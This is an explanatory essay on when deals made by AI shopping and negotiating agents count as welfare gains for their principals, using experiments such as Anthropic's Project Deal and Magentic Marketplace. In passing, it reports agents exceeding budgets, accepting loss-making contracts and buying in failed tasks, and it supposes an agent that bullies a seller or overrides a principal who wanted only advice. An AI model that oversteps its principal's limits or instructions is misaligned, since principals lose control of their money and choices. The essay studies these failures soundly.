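# When deals negotiated by AI agents count as welfare gains for their principals

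## Principals, agents and the gain from a deal

AI agents now search for products, haggle over prices and pay on people's behalf. The usual way to score their deals is to compare the price with the most the person was willing to pay. If a buyer sets a limit of $200 and her agent gets the product for $140, she counts as $60 better off. This measure is often reasonable, but it relies on the buyer's own limit, and she may have been wrong about what the product does or whether she needs it, or may have described what she wanted poorly. The agent can then follow her instructions exactly, get a good price, and still leave her worse off than if it had bought nothing. Whether she gains from a deal can therefore depend on whether we measure it against her instructions, her preferences, the preferences she would have if she knew the facts, or those she would have after thinking it over. A further question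 is what the agent should do when these standards favor different purchases.

Shopping of this kind already happens, but it is new. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment tool, available at first to some paying users in the United States, that lets agents complete purchases with a security check for each one. OpenAI expects that people will eventually delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Walmart already lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). Yet only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*.

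### The terms

The person an agent acts for is its principal. Economists and lawyers have long used both terms when describing human go-betweens such as estate agents and brokers. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) offers a workable definition of an AI agent as software that perceives, reasons and acts on its own in digital settings to achieve a principal's goals. The paper also counts firms as principals, but the question of welfare is clearest when the principal is an individual.

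An instruction is whatever the principal tells the agent to do. It can include a price limit and a manner of bargaining, such as settling quickly or not lying to the seller. A reservation price is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. When the buyer's reservation price *r* is higher than the seller's *s*, any price *p* between them gives the buyer a surplus of *r* − *p* and the seller a surplus of *p* − *s*. The two add up to *r* − *s* whatever the price, so haggling only divides this total between the buyer and the seller. A principal's stated surplus is her surplus measured against the reservation price she gave her agent.

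Maya, an invented buyer, thinks there is lead in her tap water. She tells her agent to buy a water filter for up to $200. The filter is worth $220 to her if the water contains lead and $20 if it does not, and she is 90% sure that it does. Her limit follows from those numbers, assuming she is content to go by the average:

0.9 × $220 + 0.1 × $20 = $198 + $2 = $200.

On the available evidence, however, the chance of lead is only 5%. The agent finds a seller whose minimum is $80 and pays $140. Maya's stated surplus is $200 − $140 = $60, and the seller's surplus is $140 − $80 = $60. If the agent had negotiated the price down to $100, Maya's stated surplus would have been $100 and the seller's surplus $20. None of these calculations uses the 5% chance of lead, even though at those odds the filter is worth far less to Maya than she paid.

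### Why economists presume that both sides gain

People ordinarily presume that a voluntary exchange benefits both parties. Each party can refuse and stay where she was, so she will agree only if she expects the deal to make her better off. If she is right, she gains. Friedman (1981), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, imagines self-sufficient households on separate islands that come into contact and begin to trade. Each household is safe because it can always go back to producing for itself.

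The wording deserves a close look. Friedman first states the principle for an exchange that is "voluntary and reasonably well informed". By the time the argument reaches the protection of Household A, only "voluntary" is left, and the conclusion is that a household "can never be worse off". That doesn't follow. A household that swaps its grain for a barrel of spoiled fish was free to refuse, and it is worse off all the same. (Friedman brings the condition about information back a few paragraphs later, so this is probably loose writing and not a second, bolder view.)

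The Econlib encyclopedia entry on the free market gives a more careful version. Both parties trade because each *expects* to gain, and experience then shows whether they were right, which decides whether they trade again. This is a decent safeguard for bread and newspapers, but it does very little for Maya. Lead in water has no taste, households seldom buy filters, and if her water never contained any lead, she will go on drinking it in good health and may well credit the filter.

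So the presumption needs at least three premises: each party knows what she is getting and giving up, prefers what is better for her, and chooses for herself. The economist Bernheim lists similar premises for welfare economics as a whole: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, our judgments follow coherent and stable preferences, and we seek to benefit ourselves when we choose. These premises are appealing because they turn a hard question, whether someone is better off, into one that observation can answer. Suppose a policy will lead Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. An economist who accepts the premises only needs to find out whether she would choose the salad to know whether the policy makes her better off.

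Bernheim defers to Norma because it is her life and because nobody else has access to how she feels. But Bernheim does not defer to every choice. In another example, Norma must choose between a closed red box of apples and a closed yellow box of pears. She likes apples more than pears, but she takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas, which she likes more than apples. Bernheim calls her ranking of the fruits a direct judgment, since it concerns things she cares about for their own sake, and her choice of box an indirect judgment, since the box is only a means to the fruit. Bernheim defers to indirect judgments when they are correctly informed, and Norma's was not. Maya's position with her filter is similar. She is the one to judge what safe water is worth to her, but her $200 limit also depends on a belief about what comes out of her tap.

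Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, treat preferences as evidence of welfare and deny that welfare consists in satisfying them. The evidence is good when people are looking after their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them. On this view, a person's willingness to pay $200 for something can be relied on as a measure of how much it would benefit them until there is some reason to think the measure is inaccurate.

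An essay from the American Institute for Economic Research lists six conditions that together guarantee that both sides gain from an exchange, including the absence of regret, coercion and large disparities in bargaining power. According to the essay, many exchanges that fail one of these conditions are still beneficial, even to the less well-off party. A failed condition therefore doesn't prove that anyone lost, and we have to examine the particular deal to find out.

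### What delegation adds

When Maya shops for herself, the preferences, the beliefs and the choice of product are all hers. Using an agent adds steps between her welfare and the purchase. Her welfare has to shape her preferences, her preferences and beliefs together have to produce a suitable instruction, and the agent has to turn that instruction into a suitable act. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the payment goes through.

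Even without an agent, satisfying a person's preferences may not improve their welfare. People want things that are bad for them, and, as Hausman and McPherson point out, they also want things for reasons other than self-interest. Someone who buys a filter for a stranger's kitchen may get exactly what she wants without being better off herself.

An instruction can go wrong because it rests on a false belief, as Maya's does, or because it leaves out something the principal cares about. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish what the principal cannot articulate from what the agent misreads. They expect misreading to shrink as models improve, while the principal's own uncertainty may persist. Nobody could usefully rank the whole Netflix catalogue for an agent, for example, however well the agent interpreted instructions. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem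 to writing a contract that covers every contingency, which people generally cannot do, and conclude that there will be a "wedge between human preferences and AI choice". With market prices held fixed, the resulting purchases look just as if the human had made mistakes, so an outsider could not tell from Maya's receipts whether she or her agent was at fault.

The Paypers' *Visa launches benchmark for AI shopping agents* describes Visa's test of how well agents cope with incomplete instructions. In it, 22 models each made three attempts at 15 shopping tasks in which the shopper did not state every requirement at the start. In one task, buying a television, the model had to find out the shopper's budget, the formats the set had to support, and whether the shopper wanted it for gaming. If no product fitted, the model was supposed to buy nothing. The models passed 57.2% of the tests. The five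 that uncovered the most hidden requirements passed 70.2% on average, against 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Asking good questions therefore seems to matter a lot here, though better models may just be better at everything.

In 54% of the failed runs, or roughly 23% of all runs, the model still bought something. Anyone counting completed purchases would have recorded all of these runs as successes. Some of the purchases may have been suitable, because Visa also failed models that bought before uncovering all the requirements, and such a model could have chosen a suitable product by luck.

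The last step, from instruction to act, depends on the agent's competence and on whether it serves anyone else. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, formalize this for agents that choose how much a person works. Let *U* be the person's true utility, *Û* the agent's representation of it, and *b* any other objective, such as a platform's profit. The agent picks the option with the highest *Û* + *b*. Delegation is faithful when *Û* = *U*, *b* = 0, and the agent's estimate of the person's productivity is correct. If *b* = 0 but *Û* differs from *U*, the agent can still pick the wrong option even though it serves no other objective.

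Zhang and colleagues also ran 4,500 trials in which five AI models chose among work schedules, each displayed with its hours, income and a score. Under faithful instructions, the models picked the schedule with the highest score every time. When the instructions included a conflicting objective, Anthropic's Claude largely kept to that schedule, while other models moved away from it, some mostly upward and some mostly downward. The models could read the score off the page, which makes the perfect result less impressive. When they had only a formula to work from, their agreement with the intended ranking was much lower.

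Even a perfectly faithful agent could buy Maya her filter. Zhang and colleagues compare the agent's choice with the one the person would have made directly, and they assume that the person knows her own preferences and abilities. Maya knows her preferences but is wrong about a fact concerning her water. An agent that represents her preferences correctly still needs an estimate of the chance of lead. It buys the filter if it uses her estimate, but might well not if it uses one based on the evidence. Faithfulness, understood as getting her preferences right and pursuing no other aim, does not determine which estimate the agent should use.

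One can also measure the whole gap between welfare and act, instead of measuring each step separately. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) does this by comparing the agent's objective with the principal's welfare, which in that model depends partly on her rights, and treating the divergence as a loss from using an agent. If one agent passes the job to another, the welfare that counts is still that of the ultimate principal. An advantage of this kind of measure is that it lets errors cancel. If Maya's agent had crashed before it paid, for example, it would have failed at its task, but she would have been better off.

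### Performance, gain and right conduct

People often confuse three questions about a deal like Maya's: whether the agent performed well, whether the principal gained, and whether the agent was right to act as it did.

An agent's performance is measured relative to its task. Maya's agent stayed $60 under her limit and captured half of the available surplus, which is respectable. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) similarly evaluates agents that bargain over supply contracts by comparing their play with what game theory prescribes. This shows whether an agent creates value, gives it to the other side, or destroys it by stalling or by accepting a deal it should have refused. The stated aim is to learn whether agents advance their principals' economic interests. For a firm whose payoffs the model fixes in advance, bargaining well is nearly the same as advancing those interests. But if a principal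 has misjudged her own payoff, her agent can bargain well without advancing her interests.

Whether Maya gained depends on the price, on whether her water contains lead, and on when we judge the deal. We can judge it *ex ante*, by the probabilities at the time it was made, or *ex post*, by how things turned out. Suppose her agent had bargained poorly and paid $195, but the water turned out to contain lead. The filter would then be worth $220 to her, so she would be $25 ahead *ex post*.

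Whether an agent acted rightly depends on what it knew and what Maya had authorised it to do. An agent that pays $210 for the filter breaks her limit and so acts without her permission, even if lead is later discovered and she comes out $10 ahead. An agent with no access to the evidence about her water could buy the filter for $140 and not be at fault, even though the purchase was a bad one. We would probably judge it differently if it had seen the evidence and kept quiet.

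Hadfield and Koh treat part of this as a choice for designers, who decide how agents should fill the gaps in what people tell them and when agents should defer to a human. A theory of welfare can't make that choice alone. An agent certain that the filter was a waste of money would still need a further reason to refuse to buy it, since the money is Maya's. But Shahidi and colleagues observe that people also turn to agents to improve on decisions they would otherwise make badly because they lack information. An agent that treats all of Maya's beliefs as settled can give her little help of that kind.

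## Gains measured against what the principal asked for

The simplest way to decide whether a deal left the principal better off is to take her instruction as given. She gains if the agent gets her what she asked for on better terms than the limits she set. When she names only a product and a top price, her gain is her stated surplus, which is the top price minus the price paid. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an experiment on honesty in bargaining between language models, scores buyers this way and gives both sides zero if they fail to agree.

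Suppose Maya also tells her agent to be polite, and it bullies the seller into taking another $20 off. Her stated surplus rises by $20, but the agent has disobeyed her. A standard based on the principal's instructions should therefore include whether the agent followed instructions like this one as well as stated surplus, though experiments seldom score anything but the surplus.

### Why the standard appeals

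Anyone who has the instruction and the receipt can check whether the agent met the standard. Nobody has to form a view about what is good for Maya, and the company that built her agent gets no licence to replace her wishes with its own. The standard also makes agents easy to compare. If two agents with the same limit *r* pay *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the same thing, the difference in stated surplus is

(*r* − *p*₁) − (*r* − *p*₂) = *p*₂ − *p*₁,

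so a researcher can tell which agent got the better deal without knowing the principal's limit at all.

That only works when both agents buy the same thing. To compare different purchases, or a purchase with no purchase, someone has to assign a value to each outcome, and in experiments the experimenters often do this. In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), some of the agents shopping for headphones receive a written description of the customer but no dollar budget. The experimenters privately assign each description a willingness to pay between $50 and $500.

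Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, do something similar in a simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft, where customers' agents order from the agents of restaurants and contractors. A customer's utility from an order is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*.

Here *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer wanted and 0 otherwise. *V* is the value of having the whole request met, which the experimenters set at twice the average price of the items. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed transactions. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas and live music, and flautas cost $11 on average. If she pays $10 at a restaurant with a band, she gains $22 − $10 = $12. If she pays $9 at a restaurant without one, she loses $9, because the food alone is counted as worth nothing.

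When the experimenters handed each agent the three best-matching businesses, the better models came close to the highest possible welfare. When agents had to search for themselves, the proprietary models still did better than a rule of buying from the cheapest place with the right menu. But increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred cut welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect this was partly because the models tended to accept early offers. These models are now old, so the size of the drop may well be out of date.

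Economists call values that an experimenter assigns "induced". *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) gives people and AI agents identical induced preferences so that any difference in results comes from how they bargain. But a simulated customer assigned a preference for flautas can't be mistaken about wanting them, as a real customer can. "Welfare" in these experiments means success at a task whose value the experimenters chose, and this measure applies to real customers only as far as their instructions resemble that task.

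### Limits that are not valuations

People often set a limit based on what they can afford or are willing to risk on unfamiliar software. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) show what can happen when an agent treats such a limit as the price to beat. They had nine language models haggle with one another over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its own budget, which ranged from 80% of the wholesale price to 120% of the retail price.

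Some agents exceeded the budget. The out-of-budget rate was 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and 6.3% for GPT-3.5, but only 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. This fault seems to disappear as models improve. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, which tests newer models in 9,840 supply negotiations, reports that the weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, while the strongest tier never did.

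When the budget was generous, several models sometimes paid more than the retail price, often after disclosing their budget at the seller's request. If a buyer with a $1,200 budget pays $1,100 for a laptop that retails for $1,000, her surplus measured against her budget is $100, but she has paid $100 more than the sticker price. The stronger models avoided this mistake. Across all the models, though, agents with large budgets tended to settle early, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the least favorable budget level than at the most favorable.

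A principal who raises her limit can end up paying more while her stated surplus goes up. If her limit rises by $200 and the price by $50, she appears to be $150 better off.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) used real goods with real owners and buyers, unlike most negotiation experiments. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude models trade their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person, in under ten minutes, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each participant had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for their purchases and sales.

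The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack without going back to their principals for approval. Anthropic adds that it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world. Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two, every participant had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in the goods and swapped them.

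In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus, the stronger model, completed about 2.07 more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. A lab-grown ruby went for $65 when Opus sold it and $35 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that it assigned the models at random but not the deals, so the price effects may be somewhat overstated if Opus was also better at spotting opportunities.

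The price effects only moved money between colleagues. The extra deals could have added to the total gain, unless Opus agents were closing deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

In two of the markets, the same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer, Rowan. It cost $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Rowan's agent had announced that it could spend up to $100. Measured against that limit, Rowan's stated surplus was $35 at the higher price and $62 at the lower. The $27 difference is solid because it doesn't depend on the limit, but the surplus figures themselves mean very little. Everyone had a budget of $100, and there is no reason to think Rowan valued a broken bike at that much.

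### What the participants thought of their deals

After the trading, participants ranked the bundles of purchases and sales their agents had made in the four markets. For 28 of them, the agent was Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.345). Participants also rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 0.217 points higher with Opus, which could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.378).

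Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent got worse deals and didn't seem to notice. That may be right, since a few dollars on each of several items are easy to overlook and nobody had told the participants what distinguished the markets. But Anthropic had shown them the results of all four markets before asking for their rankings, so they had evidence of any loss in front of them.

The sample was also too small to show much. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus bundle for the result to pass the usual 5% threshold. If people in general prefer it at the rate of 17 in 28, a study of this size would pass that threshold only about one time in six. The satisfaction result is consistent with anything from about a quarter of a point worse with Opus to 0.7 of a point better. So the data don't show that participants were indifferent between the two models, much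 less that the price differences were harmless.

Another possibility is that participants noticed the prices but cared more about other things. The average participant made about five deals in the real market, so a couple of dollars per deal adds up to perhaps $13. Getting a bicycle could easily matter more to them than that. For a company, price is a much better guide to whether a deal is a gain. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026), and they presumably buy goods for business reasons rather than for enjoyment.

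Several deals in Project Deal cast doubt on price as a measure of welfare gains. One participant, Mark, asked his agent to be "nice and not a haggler", because he would be trading with coworkers and wanted to help them take up hobbies. If his agent sold an item for $12 when it could have got $15, his stated surplus was $3 lower, but he may have got exactly what he asked for. Niceness seems to have cost participants little. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. Anthropic detected no savings for buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining.

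Other research gives the manner of bargaining a bigger role. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, find that people differ a good deal in how well they can instruct an agent, and that this affects their results. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition with about 120,000 negotiations between agents, using instructions written by 253 people. Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often but claimed less for themselves when they did. The competition also scored the impression an agent left on the other side, which stated surplus omits and which is roughly what Mark was worried about.

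Another employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. If the price was within his limit, his stated surplus was positive. The agent had also judged his taste correctly. The purchase went wrong because the value of a snowboard depends on how many you already have, and apparently nothing in the agent's instructions stopped it from buying a second.

Mikaela, a third participant, told her agent that it could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself. It bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. The agent followed her instructions, but her limit didn't show how much the gift was worth to her. The joke may have been worth $3 to her, though whether people gain from what they want for others is a further question. A tally of dollars would record no gain from another deal, which had no price. One employee's agent offered a day with her dog, a colleague's agent accepted,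 and the outing took place.

Ratings can capture some of what prices leave out, but they also have gaps. A fairness rating concerns how a deal treats the two parties, so the duplicate snowboard could have scored a perfect 4. An average of 4 could also come from ratings of 1 and 7 that cancel out. Satisfaction is closer to what we want to know, because the snowboard's owner could report that he had no use for the duplicate. But satisfaction also depends on what people expected, and these were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents and had $100 of its money to spend. In a survey, 46% said they would pay for such a service, which is encouraging for a first attempt, though saying yes didn't commit them to paying.

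### Preferring an adviser

Fixing what everything is worth removes some of these ambiguities. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Each color had a private value for each player, and players earned a bonus based on how much their trades added to the value of their chips. They played three games, each offering a different kind of help from the same AI model. An adviser proposed a move that the player could change, a coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a delegate made the move itself, with no veto for the player. On any turn, players could also choose to move without the help.

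When players were asked which they would want in future, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them. Yet only the delegate seemed to raise earnings. Groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the largest possible surplus. Groups with access to the delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more, compared with 0.6 more for the adviser and 2.6 more for the coach. The evidence for the delegate is suggestive at best, because its p-value of 0.033 rose to 0.10 after a correction for making three comparisons. The figure for groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment with the same rules and pay, so players were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI.

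The researchers attribute this to people filtering out much of the AI's contribution. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. After hearing from the coach, only about 30% revised their own offer. In games with the adviser, accepted trades that began with an AI proposal created about a fifth more joint surplus than trades the players devised themselves.

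A player who turned down the delegate was probably giving up money, and a special fondness for red chips can't explain her choice. But she may have valued being in charge, and keeping control cost her little. The estimated gain to an individual from having access to the delegate was about 16%, or roughly 70 cents on the average bonus of $4.50. One player who preferred the adviser explained that "I still have full control." A person who asks for advice is also telling the agent to leave the decision to her, so an agent that takes over to earn her the extra 70 cents disobeys her.

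Still, the preference may have been partly a mistake. The experimenters deliberately didn't tell players that the AI outperformed people, and waiting for its suggestion used up about ten seconds of a sixty-second turn. Zhu, Thain and colleagues also suggest that small, even swaps help to build trust. Building trust makes sense among coworkers, but much less in a single session between strangers under pseudonyms. People are similarly reluctant outside the laboratory. NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) reports that shoppers' trust in agents plummets at checkout, and that they would still rather make the final purchase themselves.

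### Better off than what?

Stated surplus compares a deal with no deal. That is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to accept an offer, but someone deciding whether to use an agent needs to compare the deal with what she would have done without the agent. Maya's agent paid $140 for her filter, $60 under her limit. If she would otherwise have bought the same filter from a website for $120, using the agent cost her an extra $20. If she would never have bought one, she gained the full stated surplus of $60, assuming her limit reflects what the filter was worth to her.

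The size of a gain can depend on whether it is compared with what a person would have done alone or with what she could have done. NEPM reported on Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston who gave Meta's agent Muse access to his email. Muse noticed that some shirts he had bought for about $70 had gone on sale, and after the store refused to match the price, it suggested wording for a request that got him $54.11 back. Lindsey could have done this himself, but said he "never would have thought of it." He therefore gained $54.11 compared with what he would have done, though nothing compared with what he could have done. The first comparison is surely the one that matters to him, but it also has to include the privacy he gave up by letting Muse into his inbox.

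Project Deal doesn't show whether employees gained more through agents than they would have by haggling for themselves, because Anthropic only compared Opus with Haiku. Some employees might have got better prices in person, and others would not have tried to sell their things at all. Magentic Marketplace also lacks a human comparison group. It compares agents' choices with the best possible choice and with those made by simple rules, such as picking at random among suitable restaurants.

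Gains can also be measured against the market as it would have been if nobody used agents. One shopper's choice of agent doesn't noticeably affect prices, but sellers may change their prices when millions of people delegate. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models this with three products of different quality, two of which are hosted by a shopping platform. Without AI, shoppers compare only those two and give too little weight to quality, because price differences stand out more. An AI agent considers all three products, weighs price and quality correctly, and picks the best one for the shopper, who can still decline to buy.

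If prices stay the same, no shopper can lose by delegating, because the product she would have bought is still available and the delegate rejects it only for something at least as good. But firms adjust their prices, and the maker of the best product, which has to keep its price down to attract shoppers who neglect quality, can charge more once delegates give quality its full weight.

This worked example uses the paper's equations. Products A, B and C have quality scores of 2, 1.5 and 1, and the platform hosts A and B. The value shoppers place on a point of quality is spread evenly from $0 to $247, but when choosing for themselves they give quality half its proper weight. Without AI, A costs $38 and B costs $14.25. With delegation, A costs $71.50, B costs $19.50 and C costs $6.50.

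Now take a shopper who values a point of quality at $200, so that A is worth $400 to her and B is worth $300. Her delegate buys A, and her surplus is $400 − $71.50 = $328.50. How much she has gained depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | What she would have had | Her gain from the delegated purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Buying nothing | $0 | +$328.50 |
| Choosing for herself at the new prices | B, for a surplus of $280.50 | +$48.00 |
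| A market without agents | A at $38, for a surplus of $362.00 | −$33.50 |

The principal is right to delegate, because if she refused, she would still face the new prices and would choose badly. But she would have been better off if nobody had delegated, even though an agent that scored its own work by stated surplus would report a large success.

These numbers describe a possible outcome, and the model doesn't imply that it is typical. When delegation lowers the prices of both hosted products, every shopper does at least as well as before. Total consumer surplus can also rise when one price goes up, if the product that was previously hard to find is good enough. Even correct advice can hurt a shopper in the model. When an assistant recommends her two best options, she can end up worse off despite lower prices, because seeing them side by side leads her to pick the cheaper one when the better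 one was worth the extra money. Guo and colleagues assume that the AI knows exactly how much each shopper values quality, which is generous.

People who don't use an agent can also benefit from other people's agents. In *Choose Your Agent*, players who had access to the delegate but never used it for an offer earned about 22% more than players in groups without AI, and slightly more than those who did use it. This may be partly because better bargainers chose to play for themselves. But the AI's offers were also open to everyone in the group, so a player could profit from accepting one without delegating.

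## Instructions that fail to express what the principal prefers

Maya told her agent what she wanted, but she was wrong about her water. Other people have the facts right and still give an instruction that doesn't match what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveler who asks an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she never thought to exclude.

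Suppose the cheap ticket costs $900 and has a 30-hour layover, while another costs $1,050 and has a three-hour layover. Each hour of waiting is as bad for her as losing $10. Counting the wait, the cheap ticket is equivalent to paying $900 + $300 = $1,200, and the other to paying $1,050 + $30 = $1,080. The agent did what she asked but left her $120 worse off than the other ticket would have. If she had set a limit of $1,500, her stated surplus would be $600, which is $150 more than with the better ticket.

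One way to tell the traveler's case from Maya's is to show each of them a full description of the purchase. The traveler objects as soon as she sees the itinerary. Maya is pleased with a $140 filter that removes lead, and would change her mind only if she learned something about her water. So the traveler's agent needed to know more about the traveler, while Maya's was missing a fact about her water. The test isn't perfect, because a mistaken belief can also make an instruction incomplete, as when a traveler doesn't mention layovers only because she thinks every flight on the route has a short one.

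### Leaving things out and being misread

In Shahidi and colleagues' terms, the traveler failed to articulate a preference. But an agent that knows people dislike 30-hour layovers and books one anyway has arguably misread her too. Whether we attribute the bad booking to her instructions or to the agent's reading of them depends on how much we expect an agent to infer.

A good agent can infer many preferences that its instructions leave out. Shahidi and colleagues describe a crowdworker who wrote that they liked games and puzzles and never took tasks that lasted over 30 minutes, paid under $10 an hour or required recording audio. An agent could reasonably infer that this person would also dislike recording video. Such guesses work because many people share the preference. But no agent could guess that our traveler has a sister in Los Angeles and would love to spend a day there, which would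 make the long layover the best part of the ticket.

How much a principal has to tell an agent also depends on the task. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so her agent needs to know little more than how she weighs one against the other. A buyer cares about light, noise, schools, the garden and many other things. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do worse when preferences have many more dimensions than people can easily express.

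### Describing preferences and showing them

Ellis and Huang tested whether people convey their preferences better by describing them or by making choices. First, 267 US adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each lottery was a set of prizes with stated odds. With those choices still in front of them, the subjects had to spend at least a minute writing a prompt that described their preferences to an AI agent. They then chose for themselves from 13 new but similar pairs.

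The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a subject's first 13 choices and gave another copy the prompt she had written. Each copy then chose for her in the new pairs. The agents' choices could determine her bonus, so she had a reason to write a useful prompt. She didn't know that the researchers would compare the agents' choices with her own.

The agent given a subject's earlier choices matched 74% of the subject's later choices, and the agent given the prompt matched 71%, a difference of less than half a question out of 13. An agent given no information about the subject matched 65%, so the prompt added about six points and the earlier choices about nine. Two earlier choices were as useful as the prompt if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to expose inconsistencies. Choices where one lottery was plainly better were less informative, presumably because nearly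 everyone makes them the same way.

Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. When Claude, rather than the subject, wrote the prompt based on the subject's 13 choices, the agent matched 73% of choices. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, while the subjects' averaged 239. A written description can therefore carry nearly all the information in the choices, although prompts written by GPT-5.4 did no better than the subjects' own.

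Some of the subjects may have failed to express their preferences because they had never worked out what rule they were following, or because they weren't following one. Shahidi and colleagues suspect that people often lack a good sense of their own preferences, and suggest that agents could help. An assistant might notice that a home buyer keeps returning to houses with large windows near parks, and ask her about it. She might then recognize a preference she had never put into words, though she might also have returned to those houses only because their photographs were better.

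People whose choices were less consistent had more trouble describing them. Ellis and Huang looked for patterns of the kind the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Suppose someone prefers a certain prize *M* to an 80% chance of a larger prize *H*. If she values gambles by their expected utility, then

*u*(*M*) > 0.8 × *u*(*H*), and therefore 0.25 × *u*(*M*) > 0.2 × *u*(*H*),

where *u* is the value she places on a prize and winning nothing counts as zero. She should therefore also prefer a 25% chance of *M* to a 20% chance of *H*. Many people switch. Three-quarters of the subjects showed at least one reversal of this general kind out of a possible four. Each reversal went with a drop of 4.1 percentage points in the match rate of the agent with the prompt and 2.6 points in that of the agent with the choices. Among people who showed none, the two agents did about equally well.

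Subjects also chose which agent would act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that turned out to match them better, which is not significantly different from guessing (p = 0.133). The sample is consistent with a true rate of about 49% to 63%, so people may have had slight insight. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. Those who chose the prompt believed it did better, when on average it did worse. This mistake is understandable, since a person reading her own instructions already knows what she meant by them.

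When the principal's prompt and choices pointed to different lotteries, an agent given both had to follow one or the other. Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. A traveler who asks for the cheapest flight but has never booked a long layover might therefore get a different ticket depending on which model she uses.

All these match rates measure agreement with what the subject herself chose later. This is a sensible test of communication, but it can't show whether her choices were good for her. If she picks the worse lottery through carelessness, an agent that makes the same mistake scores higher than one that avoids it. An agent also scores higher for matching her reversals, which some theorists regard as errors and others as reasonable attitudes to risk.

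Lotteries also rule out Maya's kind of error, because participants see the odds on the screen. Outside the laboratory, a record of someone's choices reflects both what she wants and what she believes. If Maya has bought bottled water for a year because she fears lead, an agent that learns from her purchases may well conclude that she wants a filter, and it would predict her next choice very accurately.

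### The same goal in different hands

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra gave all participants the same goal. Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer agent and another for a seller agent, which would haggle over a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. A seller who failed to reach a deal would get $18,000 for the car as a trade-in, and a buyer who failed would pay a dealer $22,000, so a deal created a $4,000 surplus to divide. Participants could test both prompts in simulated negotiations as often as they liked, and their bonus depended on the average surplus their two agents obtained. The researchers also had other people bargain with each other over the same car.

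The identity of the people behind the agents explained about 73% of the variation in results, according to notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions*. If the prompts made no difference, results would vary only because a language model gives different answers on different runs. Measured characteristics such as demographics, personality and negotiating experience explained about 17% of the variation, and the text of the prompts, converted into numbers, explained 63%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together.

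eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated shoppers, reports that the variance in outcomes was 16.5% higher when agents negotiated than when people did, and that the share of deals split evenly fell from about 35% to 14%. Women selling the car did worse than men when they bargained for themselves and better when they used agents, although the agents had no information about their principals' sex.

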